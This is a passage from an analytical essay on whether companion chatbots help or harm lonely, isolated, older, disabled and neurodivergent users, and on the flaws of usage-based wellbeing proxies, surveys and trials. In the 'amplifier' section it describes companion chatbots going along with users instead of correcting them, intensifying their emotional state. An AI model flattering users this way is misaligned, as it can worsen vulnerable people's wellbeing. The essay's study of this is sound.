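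A proxy based on attachment alone would have singled out the least lonely users in this survey. This suggests that the proxy can mislead, not that attachment relieves loneliness. The survey measured each person only once, and people with full social lives may be freer to enjoy a close relationship with a chatbot. The bonded group also contained only about 30 people, and user type accounted for 4% of the variation in loneliness.

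Type accounted for 34% of the variation in how far people felt close to others and cared for. But the questions were about how talking to the AI influenced those feelings, so the high answers from people attached to an AI are unsurprising. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI can meet immediate needs for closeness without resolving a wider lack of human connection.

Their results also differ from those of the Character.AI survey, in which people who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing. The two studies used different samples and measures, so neither result refutes the other. Neither study shows how a particular type of user would respond to using chatbots less. Finding that out would take a randomised trial for each type.

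### Companions as amplifiers

In *The AI Amplifier Effect*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that a companion chatbot intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it, because it tends to go along with the user instead of correcting them. They interviewed 30 people in romantic or intimate relationships with AI, whom they recruited mainly through the Chinese social media platform rednote. Most were women under 35, and ten also had a human partner.

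Some described large gains. One woman had modelled her chatbot on a violent former partner, then gradually reshaped it into a guide. She said it had helped her stay calm with complaints at work and feel confident after a period when she had considered suicide. Another woman said she had become more selfish and quicker to take offence. Her partner, friends and therapist had noticed a change for the worse. The therapist, who had first suggested talking to an AI, now advised her not to rely on it too much.

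These are people's own explanations of changes in their lives, and the first woman might have recovered anyway. The study recruited people whose AI relationships were continuing, so it could easily have missed those who had left because the relationship was harming them. Two of the three main researchers had tried AI intimacy themselves. This helped participants speak freely, but the researchers acknowledge that it may have inclined them towards favourable interpretations.

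The amplifier idea is also hard to test afterward, because one can say that anyone who improved was already improving. A proper test would measure people's state first, randomly assign some of them to use a companion, and check whether the effects differed as predicted. If the idea is right, heavy use is most dangerous for people who are already withdrawing from others. A limit might then help them but deprive someone who is recovering of support.

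Whether a chatbot helps or harms someone can also depend on which part of their life is measured. In the interviews, eight participants said that relying on AI had made them less motivated to engage with friends and family, and at least two of them also reported substantial benefits. A young man who had been bullied at school described his conversations as healing. A young woman said that her abilities had improved and that "I no longer need to rely on any men or friends." She considered this a gain, but a company using offline contact as a proxy for wellbeing would count it as a loss.

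### False alarms

A company that accepts that people differ might drop the uniform target and act only on users who show signs of trouble. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. It said such figures were its best current estimates and might change materially as its methods improved.

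Suppose that 0.15% is the true rate, and that a detector catches 90% of the users concerned and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The detector's two rates are invented because OpenAI has not published them for its own system. In a million users, the detector would give the following results.

| | Heightened attachment | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
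| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only about 12% of the flags are correct, even though the detector is rarely wrong about any one person. Most flags are false alarms because unaffected users outnumber affected ones by more than 600 to 1. If 5% of users were affected, about 83% of the same detector's flags would be correct. At the lower rate, the company would have to cut wrongful flags to about 0.14% of unaffected users for half its flags to be correct.

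OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote to its estimates. It describes a trade-off between precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe conversations that the system detects). It says that useful recall requires tolerating some false positives, and compares this to testing for a rare disease.

Isolated people may set off more false alarms than other users, because their messages can suggest that they are neglecting friends when they have none. A man who lives alone may truthfully tell ChatGPT that it is the only one he has spoken to all day. He is also likely to have long conversations and mention few other people.

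Suppose one user in ten is isolated, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of these users and about 0.56% of the rest. The overall rate of wrongful flags is still 1%, but isolated people account for half the false alarms. Unhealthy attachment may well be more common among them. If they also made up half the true cases, a flag would be as likely to be right for an isolated person as for anyone else, at about 12%. A company that checked only how often its flags were right would then miss that isolated people were about nine times as likely as others to be wrongly flagged.

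Many false alarms can be worth accepting if missing a case is much worse than raising a false alarm. The 150 people the detector misses may include some in serious trouble. A stricter threshold would flag fewer contented users but miss more people who need help. Doctors handle the same problem by following a cheap screening test with a more careful one. Similarly, a company could ask a flagged user a question before changing how the chatbot behaves.

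A second check would make the company more certain that a user is strongly attached to the chatbot, a trait that often goes with harm. It would still not establish that using the chatbot less would help that person, because the effect of cutting down depends on what else they have in their life.

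## Isolated older people and disabled people: what the chatbot replaces

A false alarm does little harm if the person it sends away from the chatbot finds something better to do. The third premise is that people generally will, but this depends on what the chatbot has displaced.

### What would have filled the hour

Sometimes the chatbot replaces company, as when a man who used to play cards on Thursdays stays at home and chats instead. At other times it replaces little, because the alternative was an empty afternoon. A chatbot can also make company possible, by helping a woman rehearse a phone call she has been dreading, or by doing her paperwork so that she has enough energy for a visitor. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) lists this kind of use among the reasons people turn to chatbots for companionship, and compares the chatbots to training wheels for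 human contact.

The effect of cutting an hour is a subtraction:

gain from an hour less = value of what fills the hour − value of the hour with the chatbot

In this example, with invented values, an hour with a friend is worth 3 points of wellbeing, an hour with a chatbot 1 and an empty hour 0. The card player gains 3 − 1 = 2 points by going back to his club. The person with the empty afternoon loses 1 point. The woman with the phone call loses 4, because her hour with the chatbot was worth 1 and led to a conversation worth 3.

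If an hour with the chatbot has some value, cutting it helps only when it was replacing company and that company is still available. If the hour is itself harmful, for example because it drains someone's savings, cutting it helps whatever fills the gap. But supporters of a target then need evidence of that harm, and whether the chatbot displaces company is no longer relevant to their argument.

The main evidence for displacement is the year-long study of Character.AI users, in which heavier use was associated with less time with others in person. Zhang and colleagues found a similar association for companionship use and for sharing personal information. But they counted only in-person contact, so a housebound woman who phones her daughter every day would appear to have no company.

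### Trials with people who live alone

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025) reports a trial of 73 people aged 65 or over in and around Tokyo who lived alone and felt lonely. The researchers randomly assigned 36 to four weeks with a small talking robot and 37 to a control group that received nothing. Two people dropped out of the robot group and three out of the control group. The remaining 68 had an average age of 82, and 64 were women.

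Loneliness, on a scale from 20 to 80, fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the control group. The difference of 3.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 5.9, so the true effect could be very small. The 3.1-point difference is also well short of the 7 points the researchers treated as meaningful when they planned the trial. Psychological wellbeing, on a scale from 0 to 25, rose by 1.9 points more in the robot group than in the control group. Participants knew which group they were in, so some of those with the robot may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

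Trained human operators working in shifts around the clock, not a chatbot, wrote the robot's replies, and relatives could also send messages through it. The trial therefore shows that lonely people benefit modestly from attentive conversation delivered by a machine, but it does not show whether they would benefit if a machine also wrote the replies. Use was light, averaging 5.5 exchanges a day.

Participants' contact with friends and relatives did not change detectably compared with the control group. This is some reassurance that the chatbot did not replace human contact, but four weeks is a short time for friendships to lapse, and a trial of this size could easily miss a small change.

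To see who improved most, *Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) pooled the robot group with the control group, which had received the robot after the trial. Loneliness fell most among people who had the least social contact beforehand, and the fall was about 2 points larger for each step down a three-step scale of contact. Individual changes ranged from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 13, so some people became considerably lonelier while they had the robot.

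One would expect this pattern if the robot filled empty time, but the analysis had no control group, and the researchers present it only as a hypothesis for future trials. The group that received the robot first also appears to have improved more than the group that received it later, judging by the averages in the two papers, but it improved less in the second paper's regression. Adjusting for other factors could explain the reversal, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the result.

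Reviews of the wider research disagree. Satake, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety*, found 17 studies of older people without cognitive impairment, ten of them on people living alone. Loneliness fell by about a third of a standard deviation from the start to the end of the studies. But this calculation compares people only with themselves, and researchers often recruit people at a lonely time, when many would feel better a few weeks later without any help.

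*Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* (Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026) included only randomised trials. It found a small benefit for depression but no significant effect on loneliness, which only three of its eight trials measured. The confidence interval for loneliness runs from a very large benefit to a large harm, so the result is too uncertain to show that companions don't work.

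Both reviews mostly cover outdated technology. Satake and colleagues found only one study that used a large language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, and none that measured social isolation with a validated scale. The studies they reviewed could therefore show whether people felt less lonely, but not whether they were seeing fewer people.

### Companionship and dependence in Guangzhou

Chen, Yang and Chang (2026) surveyed 427 people aged 60 or over in the Chinese city of Guangzhou for *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*. Of these, 168 had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous three months. Most of these users named Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot of the kind people use now.

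The users had fewer friends and relatives to turn to than the non-users but were less lonely. After adjustment for factors such as health, income and recent bereavement, the gap on a loneliness scale from 3 to 9 was 1.6 points for people with few ties, 1.2 for people with an average number and 0.7 for people with many.

Among the users, however, each extra point of emotional dependence on a five-point scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness. Dependence meant things such as feeling unsettled when the chatbot was unavailable or finding it hard to stop using it. As a rough comparison across the two analyses, an isolated user who scored two points above average for dependence would be about as lonely as an isolated person who didn't use AI for company. How often people used the chatbot had no clear link with loneliness.

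A limit on hours would therefore have been a poor way to find the lonely users in this sample, and a question about dependence would have worked better. But participants answered only once, as in the Character.AI survey, so the results can't show whether loneliness or dependence came first. The users were also more educated and more confident with smartphones, and they may have been less lonely to begin with.

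### ElliQ in New York

The New York State Office for the Aging gives some older residents ElliQ, a talking tabletop device made by Intuition Robotics. ElliQ starts conversations, gives reminders, suggests activities and places video calls. Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026), which the site labels as AI-assisted, cites the Associated Press as reporting that the office had placed about 750 of the roughly 900 devices it had acquired.

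The office reports a 95% reduction in loneliness. Taken literally, this would mean that loneliness had almost disappeared, a far larger effect than any in the trials. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024) explains the figure with how often people used the device each day and the share of interactions related to wellbeing, neither of which measures loneliness. The 95% is most likely the share of users who said they felt less lonely, which could include people who felt only slightly better.

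According to Entrepreneur's *'She Makes Me Laugh'*, the 95% figure covers people who used ElliQ for at least 30 days, which leaves out anyone who gave up sooner. If 100 people received the device and 60 were still using it after a month, 95% would mean 57 of the original 100. The number who gave up may be much lower than in this example, but the percentage can't be interpreted without it.

*Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* reports a lower figure for what seems to be a similar question. Of 173 people who used ElliQ over 30 days, 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with it. Some users were surprised or annoyed when the device began conversations unprompted. None of these figures comes with a control group, so they are evidence that many people like ElliQ and believe it helps, but not proof that it reduces loneliness.

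Hoodline reports that active users interact with ElliQ about 37 times a day for a total of about 23 minutes, or about 37 seconds each time. A company would classify these people as heavy users if it counted interactions, but not if it counted minutes. The number of interactions is also high partly because ElliQ starts many of them itself.

Users' accounts include examples of all three relations to company. *This robot helps rural seniors stay healthier* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report, describes 85-year-old Jan Worrell, who received a companion robot through a programme in Washington State so that she could go on living alone in an isolated house, in an area where people can go days without seeing anyone. Whether the robot replaces company depends on the alternative it is compared with. On an ordinary afternoon, it probably replaces none. But if she would otherwise have moved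 in with relatives or to a residential home, it may also be helping her do without the company she would have had there.

Fortune (2026) reports that another user plays virtual bingo through ElliQ with hundreds of other older people around the country. He also sometimes has to tell the device to leave him alone. His bingo games are time with other people as well as time with a machine, but they would count against him under a target for less use.

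### Ten hours a day in Hubei

The case of an 84-year-old woman in Hubei, China, is much more worrying. The Indian newspaper The Tribune reported that her family discovered she had fallen in love with an AI character. She was spending up to ten hours a day watching videos with him and other characters, had paid thousands of yuan for the service, and wrote him love letters by hand.

Ten hours is most of a waking day. Even if she had been alone for much of that time before, the habit very likely displaced something, since it would leave little time for neighbours, exercise or a phone call from her family. She was also losing money, which is a harm however she would otherwise have spent the day. A provider that saw these figures would have good reason to step in without waiting for a trial.

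The report describes her as lonely but doesn't cover how she spent her days before, or how she fared after her family found out. It also can't show how common such cases are. It does show that use can be far more extreme than anything tested in the trials described above. Results from five or six exchanges a day with a robot, or 23 minutes with ElliQ, don't predict the effects of ten hours with a character that someone believes she loves. The small benefits in Tokyo are therefore compatible with the harm in Hubei, and a company that cited the Tokyo trial to defend unlimited use would be misusing it.

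The case also supports several remedies. A spending limit would have protected her money however many hours she spent with the chatbot. A cap on hours would have freed most of her day, but she would still have needed someone to help her fill it.

### Aid and company in disabled people's lives

These studies provide little evidence about disabled people. Murayama and Takase excluded people with physical or cognitive impairments from their trial. In Guangzhou, 71 of the participants had difficulty with everyday personal activities, but Chen and colleagues did not analyse them separately. One exception is a 12-week study of 50 people aged 60 or over who lived alone with chronic pain in their muscles or joints. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* reports that loneliness fell significantly among those given an enhanced set of voice-assistant routines. Both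 groups used a voice assistant twice a day, so the result favours one way of using it over another but can't show how either compares with not using one.

There is even less evidence on people who are housebound or have an energy-limiting illness, and on people with impaired speech or sight. The case for treating them as atypical users rests mainly on what a chatbot can do for them. It can read a hospital letter aloud to someone with impaired sight, or turn a few words into a full message for someone who finds speaking or typing slow. In such cases the chatbot is an aid, and using it less is no more a sign of wellbeing than spending fewer hours in a wheelchair. The worries about dependence and displacement apply in full when these users talk to a chatbot for company.

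Total hours of use combine time spent chatting with a chatbot and time spent using it for practical tasks. In an invented example, two people each use a chatbot for three hours a day. One, who has little energy because of an illness, spends two hours on forms, shopping and messages to friends, and one hour chatting. The other chats for all three hours. A two-hour limit would treat them the same. The woman who is ill would probably keep the forms, because they have deadlines, and give up some of the messages to her friends, which would reduce her contact with other people.

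An impairment can also make the same task take longer. A person who selects letters one at a time may need an hour for an exchange that others finish in ten minutes, so her score on a proxy based on time spent partly reflects her disability.

Aid is hard to separate from company because the same device often provides both. LeadingAge, an association of service providers for older people, reports that companionship accounts for 50% of ElliQ use and health and wellness for 24%. When a New York widow fell in her television room, ElliQ detected her call and phoned her neighbour and then her daughter, according to Fortune (2023). She also valued the device as someone to talk to. If she had kept it only for emergencies, she might have had it switched off when she fell.

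The balance can also shift over time. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for a year and found that those who used chatbots more intensively at the start later used them more for companionship, even after adjusting for how many had originally come for companionship. The finding may not apply to someone who begins by asking a general-purpose chatbot for help with her post. But a company that exempted aid from a limit would have to check now and then that the use was still mainly aid.

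An aid can also harm a person's social life. If a neighbour comes every Tuesday to read a woman her letters and stays for tea, a chatbot that reads them removes the reason for the visit. If she hates having to ask for help, she gains independence and privacy, but she may lose her only regular visitor.

### The argument that isolated people lose most

In *How AI companions could deepen social inequality* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, September 2026), Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan present the most serious challenge to the case for heavy use. They accept that people differ but argue that isolated people are the ones chatbots harm. *The Loneliness Divide* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes the paper as a framework based on existing research, not a new trial.

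According to this account, people with strong ties use companions as a supplement. They might rehearse a hard conversation or calm down until a friend is free. Isolated people use companions as a substitute, and as they get less practice with other people, they gradually lose the skills that friendship requires, which the paper calls social deskilling. Companions therefore benefit people who already have many friends and leave those with few more cut off.

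Early research on the internet offers a precedent. In 1998, a team led by the psychologist Robert Kraut reported that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. In a follow-up of the same households, published in 2002, the team found that most of this harm had faded. But in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less. The team called this the rich-get-richer model.

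SmarterArticles argues that companions should make the pattern worse, because even a lonely person in a 1990s chat room was talking to other people. This is a fair point about what isolated users stand to lose, but the same difference weakens the comparison for everyone else. Extraverts online presumably benefited by reaching more people, which a companion can't help them do.

The evidence on isolated users is mixed. The Character.AI survey found no sign that companionship use made up for a lack of confidants, but the results from Guangzhou and Tokyo were most favourable among people with the fewest ties. Age may explain part of the disagreement. A 25-year-old with few friends has decades to make more, and has a great deal to lose if a chatbot takes away the practice or the motivation. An 85-year-old who has outlived most of her friends has fewer opportunities to make new ones.

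The two sides also measure different things, so neither result would refute the other. The trials mostly measured loneliness over a few weeks, whereas deskilling would take much longer and would appear first in how often people see others. A chatbot that replaces company can relieve someone's loneliness this month and still leave them with fewer friends in three years.

Part of the evidence SmarterArticles cites that chatbots replace people is a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Of these students, 90% were lonely, and 3% said, unprompted, that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. SmarterArticles comments that the chatbot was doing something for these students that no person in their lives was doing. If so, it was not replacing anyone, though it could still have made the students less likely to seek help from people later, which is a reasonable but separate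 worry.

An empty afternoon can also stay empty because of the chatbot. A widower who has nobody to talk to in January may receive an invitation to lunch in March and decline it, since he now has someone to talk to at home. In January the chatbot replaced nothing, and by March it was replacing company. A company that had classified him as isolated and exempted him from any limit would not notice the change. The reverse can happen as well, if a winter of conversation leaves him in better spirits and he accepts. (Some people decline such invitations because they do not want company, which raises a separate question about whose goals a target should serve.)

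Even if the inequality argument is right, it gives only limited support to a uniform target for reducing use. It implies that isolated people need contact with other people, which a time limit doesn't provide. The recommendations that SmarterArticles reports include restrictions on manipulative features, crisis procedures and support for real-world connection, but no cap on hours.

### When the institution makes the substitution

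A chatbot can displace human contact without the user choosing it. A council or an insurer might decide that a client with a talking device needs fewer visits from a care worker. Her time with the device might not change, and no measure of her use would show that she had lost those visits.

The worry is understandable because a device that costs little to run can look attractive beside a care worker's wages, and descriptions of ElliQ can encourage the comparison. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors, but ElliQ isn’t one-size-fits-all* (2023) says it can do many of the things a caregiver would, such as measuring heart rate. When New York announced the programme, Lodewick (2022) described the mission of the Office for the Aging as helping people to stay in their communities while avoiding high levels of publicly financed care.

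The office could have good motives for that mission, since most older people would rather live at home than in an institution, and the mission doesn't show that the office has cut anyone's visits because of ElliQ. A study could test this by comparing how clients' hours of human care change after they get a device with how they change for similar clients who don't get one. If hours fell because of the device, a usage limit would be a particularly bad remedy, because it would restrict clients' use of the device after the agency had already cut their visits.

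### Evidence that would decide the question

A better trial would randomly assign isolated people to a companion chatbot on top of their usual support, to their usual support alone, or to regular visits from a person. Chen and colleagues propose comparisons of this kind. It would need to last at least a year and record how often participants saw or spoke to others in person, by phone or by video. At the end, the researchers could ask a random half of the chatbot users to cut down, since a target would require that change. The two accounts predict different results.

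| Measurement | If the chatbot fills empty time | If the chatbot replaces people |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness after one month | Falls | May also fall |
| Contact with others after one year | Stays the same or rises | Falls, most of all among those who had least |
| Response to invitations | Users accept as often as non-users | Users decline more often |
| Effect of cutting down | Loneliness rises and contact does not | Contact recovers, at least partly |

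The first row is where most of the existing evidence lies, and it is the least useful for telling the accounts apart.

Such a trial would also have to be far larger than those so far. Murayama and Takase planned for about 36 people in each group because they hoped to detect a difference of 7 points. By the same kind of calculation, they would have needed roughly 170 to 180 people in each group to reliably detect the 3 points they found. Testing whether the effect differs by 3 points between people with many ties and people with few would take about four times as many people.

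Those numbers are large for a university team but not for a state that has already handed out hundreds of devices. Hoodline mentions people on waiting lists for ElliQ. If New York gave out the next devices to them by lottery and followed everyone for a year, those still waiting would be the control group the programme has lacked.

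## Neurodivergent people and what a score means

Such a trial would rely on questionnaires about loneliness and social contact, as most existing studies do. The fourth premise is that a given score on such a proxy means the same thing for everyone. This is especially doubtful for neurodivergent people, whose minds work differently from most people's. They include autistic people and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Many questionnaires ask about social habits in which these groups differ from the majority, whether or not they are unhappy.

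### When scores are comparable

Measurement equivalence requires that equally lonely people give the same answer to a question on average, whatever group they belong to. In a simple model, the average answer depends on two numbers, a starting point and a slope:

average answer = starting point + slope × underlying loneliness

In an invented example, people say how often they feel isolated, from 1 (never) to 4 (always), and underlying loneliness runs from 0 to 4. Each point of loneliness raises everyone's answer by 0.5, but answers start at 1 for non-autistic people and at 2 for autistic people, who spend more time alone by choice. At a loneliness of 2, a non-autistic person answers 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, and an autistic person answers 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. Anyone comparing the two answers would wrongly conclude that the autistic person was lonelier.

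Researchers could still use this question to measure change, because a given rise in loneliness moves the answer by the same amount in both groups. They could not use it to compare how lonely the two groups are, and a company could not apply one cut-off to everybody. If the same rise also moved the answer by different amounts in each group, even changes would not be comparable.

Researchers can't observe loneliness directly, so they estimate it from the whole questionnaire, then check whether people from different groups with the same estimate answer each question alike. *The Relationships, Employment, Autonomy, and Life Satisfaction (REALS) Measures for Autistic Adults* describes this check, known as differential item functioning. It flags a question that one group agrees with more readily, or that separates high from low levels of the trait better in one group. The check can only find questions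 that work differently from the rest. If every question overstated autistic people's loneliness by the same amount, the estimate would be too high as well, and the check would flag none of them.

### How a contented person can score as deprived

The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 questions, each scored from 1 to 4, so totals range from 20 to 80. The OpenAI and MIT trial used an eight-question version. Grace, Remington and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating measures to assess loneliness in autistic adults*, asked 203 autistic adults in the UK to complete the full scale and comment on it. One participant reported often feeling isolated from others but explained that avoiding people was the goal. Another had little in common with the people nearby because those people were not neurodivergent, but said this did not cause loneliness.

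If someone answers four questions two points higher for reasons unrelated to loneliness, their total score rises by 8 points, slightly more than the change Murayama and Takase treated as meaningful in their robot trial.

The Lubben Social Network Scale measures how many social ties a person has rather than how they feel. Its question about how many people someone can talk to about private matters closely resembles the one in the Character.AI survey. *Differences in Loneliness and Social Isolation among Community-Dwelling Older Adults* gives the scoring: no points for nobody, 1 for one person, 2 for two, 3 for three or four, 4 for five to eight, and 5 for nine or more. A total below 12 out of 30 counts as social isolation, according to *Social Isolation and Loneliness among Near-Centenarians and Centenarians*. The table shows scores for two invented people.

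| Question | Autistic woman with a sister and two close friends | Man with many contacts and no confidant |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives in touch each month | 1 | 5 |
| Relatives to call on for help | 1 | 1 |
| Relatives to confide in | 1 | 0 |
| Friends in touch each month | 2 | 5 |
| Friends to call on for help | 2 | 1 |
| Friends to confide in | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 12 |

The scale classes the woman as isolated and the man as not isolated, although she has three people to confide in and he has none. Her low score is still useful, because Lubben treats isolation as a lack of spare ties, and she would be in difficulty if her sister fell ill and a friend moved away. But the scale has no question about whether she wants more people in her life, so a low score is a better sign of risk than of unhappiness.

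Dependence scales like the one Fang and colleagues used raise a similar problem, because they count needing or missing the chatbot as a sign of dependence. An autistic man who relies on a chatbot to check the tone of his emails may need it, and losing a familiar routine may upset him whether or not he feels attached to the chatbot. Participants in the trial averaged 1.45 out of 5 for dependence after the first week, so even a moderate score would make him look unusual.

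The trial offers weak evidence that practical need affects these scores. Longer daily use was more strongly linked to dependence among people assigned impersonal topics than among people who could talk about anything. This would be unexpected if the scale measured only emotional attachment. But people can also become attached to a chatbot while discussing history, so the result doesn't settle what the scale measures.

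### Tests in autistic adults

Most research on loneliness in autistic adults has used scales written for the general population. The review *Loneliness in autistic adults* found 34 studies, of which 22 used questionnaires, most often a version of the UCLA scale. Researchers have since begun to test whether such questionnaires work the same way for autistic people.

The Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire measures whether people feel they belong and whether they feel like a burden to others. *A Measurement Invariance Analysis of the Interpersonal Needs Questionnaire* compared the answers of 342 autistic and 353 non-autistic adults and found that the questions related differently to the underlying feelings in the two groups, so their scores can't be meaningfully compared. Scores on a second scale, which measures fearlessness about death, were comparable. Each scale therefore has to be checked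 separately, and the one that failed is much closer to what a company would want to know about a user's social life.

Love and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the UCLA scale in a study funded by Aspect, an Australian autism organisation. After interviewing ten autistic adults and consulting 13 experts, they simplified the wording, explained unclear terms and dropped three questions. They then gave the new version to 416 autistic and 212 non-autistic people. After they removed one more question as redundant, five of the remaining 16 still worked differently in the two groups, including questions about belonging to a group, sharing interests and being left out. The researchers dropped one of these and kept the other four because the difference was small or the question covered an essential part of loneliness.

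Even on this fairer scale, autistic participants were lonelier by about 1.3 standard deviations. This is a large gap, so their loneliness should not be dismissed as a fault in the questions.

Grace and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Their participants averaged 60 on the UCLA scale, compared with 39 in a general population sample. Misleading answers to four questions could account for at most 12 points of that 21-point gap. When asked directly how often they felt lonely, 66% of participants said at least some of the time, compared with 21% of the general population. The samples were not matched, and lonely people may be more willing to take part in a study of loneliness, but the differences are very large.

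The UCLA scores also correlated with answers to the direct question, at 0.53 if higher numbers mean lonelier on both. Grace and colleagues conclude that the scale may be good enough as a marker of loneliness in autistic adults. That is reasonable for ranking autistic people against one another, but a correlation can't validate a cut-off. Adding 8 points to every participant's score would leave the correlation unchanged but class many more of them as lonely. Grace and colleagues also warn that the scale may over- or underestimate how lonely people are.

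Supporters of offline contact as a target can cite *Experiences of social isolation and loneliness in middle-aged and older autistic adults* (Stewart, Luedecke and colleagues, 2024), a study of 265 autistic and 163 non-autistic people aged 40 to 93. On the Lubben social network and UCLA loneliness scales, people with fewer ties were lonelier in both groups, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47. In the autistic group, 28% had had no contact with friends in the past month, compared with 8% of the non-autistic group, and loneliness rose with age only among the autistic participants. A company that assumed autistic users with few friends were content would often be wrong.

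A correlation of −0.50 means that the number and closeness of ties account for about a quarter of the variation in loneliness, which leaves room for many exceptions. The similar correlations also don't show that a Lubben score of 9 means the same in both groups, because a correlation doesn't change if everyone in one group scores a few points higher or lower. *Theory of Mind Mediates the Association Between Autistic Traits and Social Isolation* cites research by Stewart and colleagues as showing that the scale has very good or excellent properties in older autistic people. But in the 2024 study, Stewart and colleagues reported only that answers to its questions were consistent with one another, and said they knew of no study of its wider properties in autistic people.

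The fourth premise is therefore more accurate for comparing autistic people with each other than for judging how lonely each of them is. Higher loneliness scores generally indicate greater loneliness among autistic people, but a cut-off taken from the general population may still misclassify many of them.

### Masking and the cost of company

Under a target for more offline contact, an hour with other people counts as a gain. For some autistic people, that hour is also hard work because of masking, or hiding autistic traits to fit in, for example by forcing eye contact or rehearsing small talk. One participant in Grace and colleagues' study could do many of the sociable things on the UCLA scale but didn't enjoy them and found it draining to try to seem normal.

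Surveys have generally found that autistic adults who mask more are more anxious and depressed. The effort of masking may cause some of this distress, but anxious people may also mask more, and bullying could lead to both. Masking can also help someone keep a job or avoid hostility. These findings are a reason to doubt that every extra hour of company helps, but they don't justify advising against company.

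Suppose a chatbot persuades an autistic man to go to an office party. He masks for three hours and spends the next day recovering, too tired to meet a friend as planned. His offline contact may have gone up by two hours, even though he missed the visit he would have enjoyed.

Masking can also hide loneliness. Grace and colleagues point out that an autistic person might report often feeling outgoing and friendly if they think of how they behave while masking, but rarely if they think of how they behave otherwise. Someone who masks well enough to have a busy social life could meet a contact target and seem not to be lonely on parts of a loneliness questionnaire, while feeling that nobody knows them.

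In 2012, the sociologist Damian Milton argued that autistic and non-autistic people often misunderstand each other, so the difficulty isn't only on the autistic side. He called this the double empathy problem. Experiments on the idea have had mixed results. If it is right, whom someone spends time with matters a great deal. An evening with another autistic person who shares an interest may need little masking, while the same time with colleagues may need a lot. A proxy that counts hours or contacts doesn't measure this difference.

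A serious objection to letting people avoid tiring company is that avoidance can keep a fear going. Someone who never practises conversation may also find it harder each year, and friendships that later become easy take some effort at first. When a person cancels plans, they may be recovering from too much masking or avoiding something they would like to be able to do, and a chatbot would need to know which.

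### Company, rehearsal and working alongside

Autistic people's loneliness often has more to do with social environments that don't accommodate them than with a lack of interest in others, according to *Can Chatbot Companions Alleviate Loneliness in Autistic Users?* (2026) by Hollis and colleagues. They use theories of loneliness, and methods researchers often propose for reducing it, to examine whether companion chatbots could help. They conclude that the chatbots may give temporary support, but that designs based on conventional ideas of communication and friendship could leave autistic users more isolated or dependent.

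This is an argument about what chatbots could do, not a trial of their effects, but it explains why a companion chatbot might appeal to someone who wants company but finds most company exhausting. The user can spend an hour on one subject without the chatbot objecting, and doesn't have to make eye contact. The user also doesn't have to give anything in return, which is restful but removes a large part of friendship. Someone who relies on a chatbot may get little practice in noticing when another person is tired or needs help.

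*Tinged with Heartbreak* (Hollis, 2026) describes a middle-aged autistic businesswoman, called Andrea in the study, whose six-month relationship with a companion on the app Replika ended when a software update corrupted him. A limit on her daily use would not have prevented the update, although it might have made her less attached. The case can't show how often this happens, especially since Hollis found her through a forum for Replika users. But it shows a risk that a person's current wellbeing score wouldn't measure, because a relationship that makes someone happy can still depend entirely on a company's product decisions.

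Other uses are meant to make contact with people easier. *SocialWise* (Tang, 2025) presents a tool for rehearsing conversations. A user picks a scenario such as ordering food, speaks or types to a simulated partner, and gets feedback on how it went. Tang argues that speech therapy can help with taking turns and staying on topic, but that cost, location and the supply of therapists limit it. A user who practises for a month before trying a café would look, until that first visit, like someone retreating into a chatbot.

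Autistic people are also interested in using chatbots to handle social difficulties at work. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) summarises a study in which participants valued the models' courteous, clear communication. It also cites researchers who built a chatbot to encourage balanced conversation between neurodivergent people and their peers, and warned that such tools might replace relationships or make them less genuine.

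The same help can add to masking. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) examines ChatGPT's benefits for autistic users and its risks, which include automating masking and weakening their privacy. A chatbot that rewrites blunt emails may save someone an hour of worry each day, but it may also keep colleagues from learning how that person normally writes, so the need for rewriting remains. Rehearsal tools carry a similar risk if their feedback rewards users for seeming less autistic.

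Some people use chatbots to calm down and describe them as listeners who are always available, even when professional care isn't. That may help an autistic adult who is overwhelmed at midnight. But feeling calmer that night doesn't show whether the person will be coping better a month later, or will have put off looking for a therapist.

There is less evidence on ADHD. *Two's a Crowd* (2026) interviewed 14 professional software developers with ADHD in the United States about copresence, which means working alongside another person or an AI. The group was small and everyone in it had industry experience, so it can't represent people whose ADHD keeps them out of work.

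Copresence is nevertheless a clear example of use that a time target could misclassify. A woman with ADHD might keep a chatbot open for four hours while she does her taxes, having it break the job into steps and reporting back after each one. Her session is long because the job is long, and a prompt to take a break could make her lose the concentration she came for. But she might also spend three of those hours on an interesting side conversation and leave the taxes undone. Whether she finished the form would be more informative than how long the chatbot was open.

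### One reply and three readers

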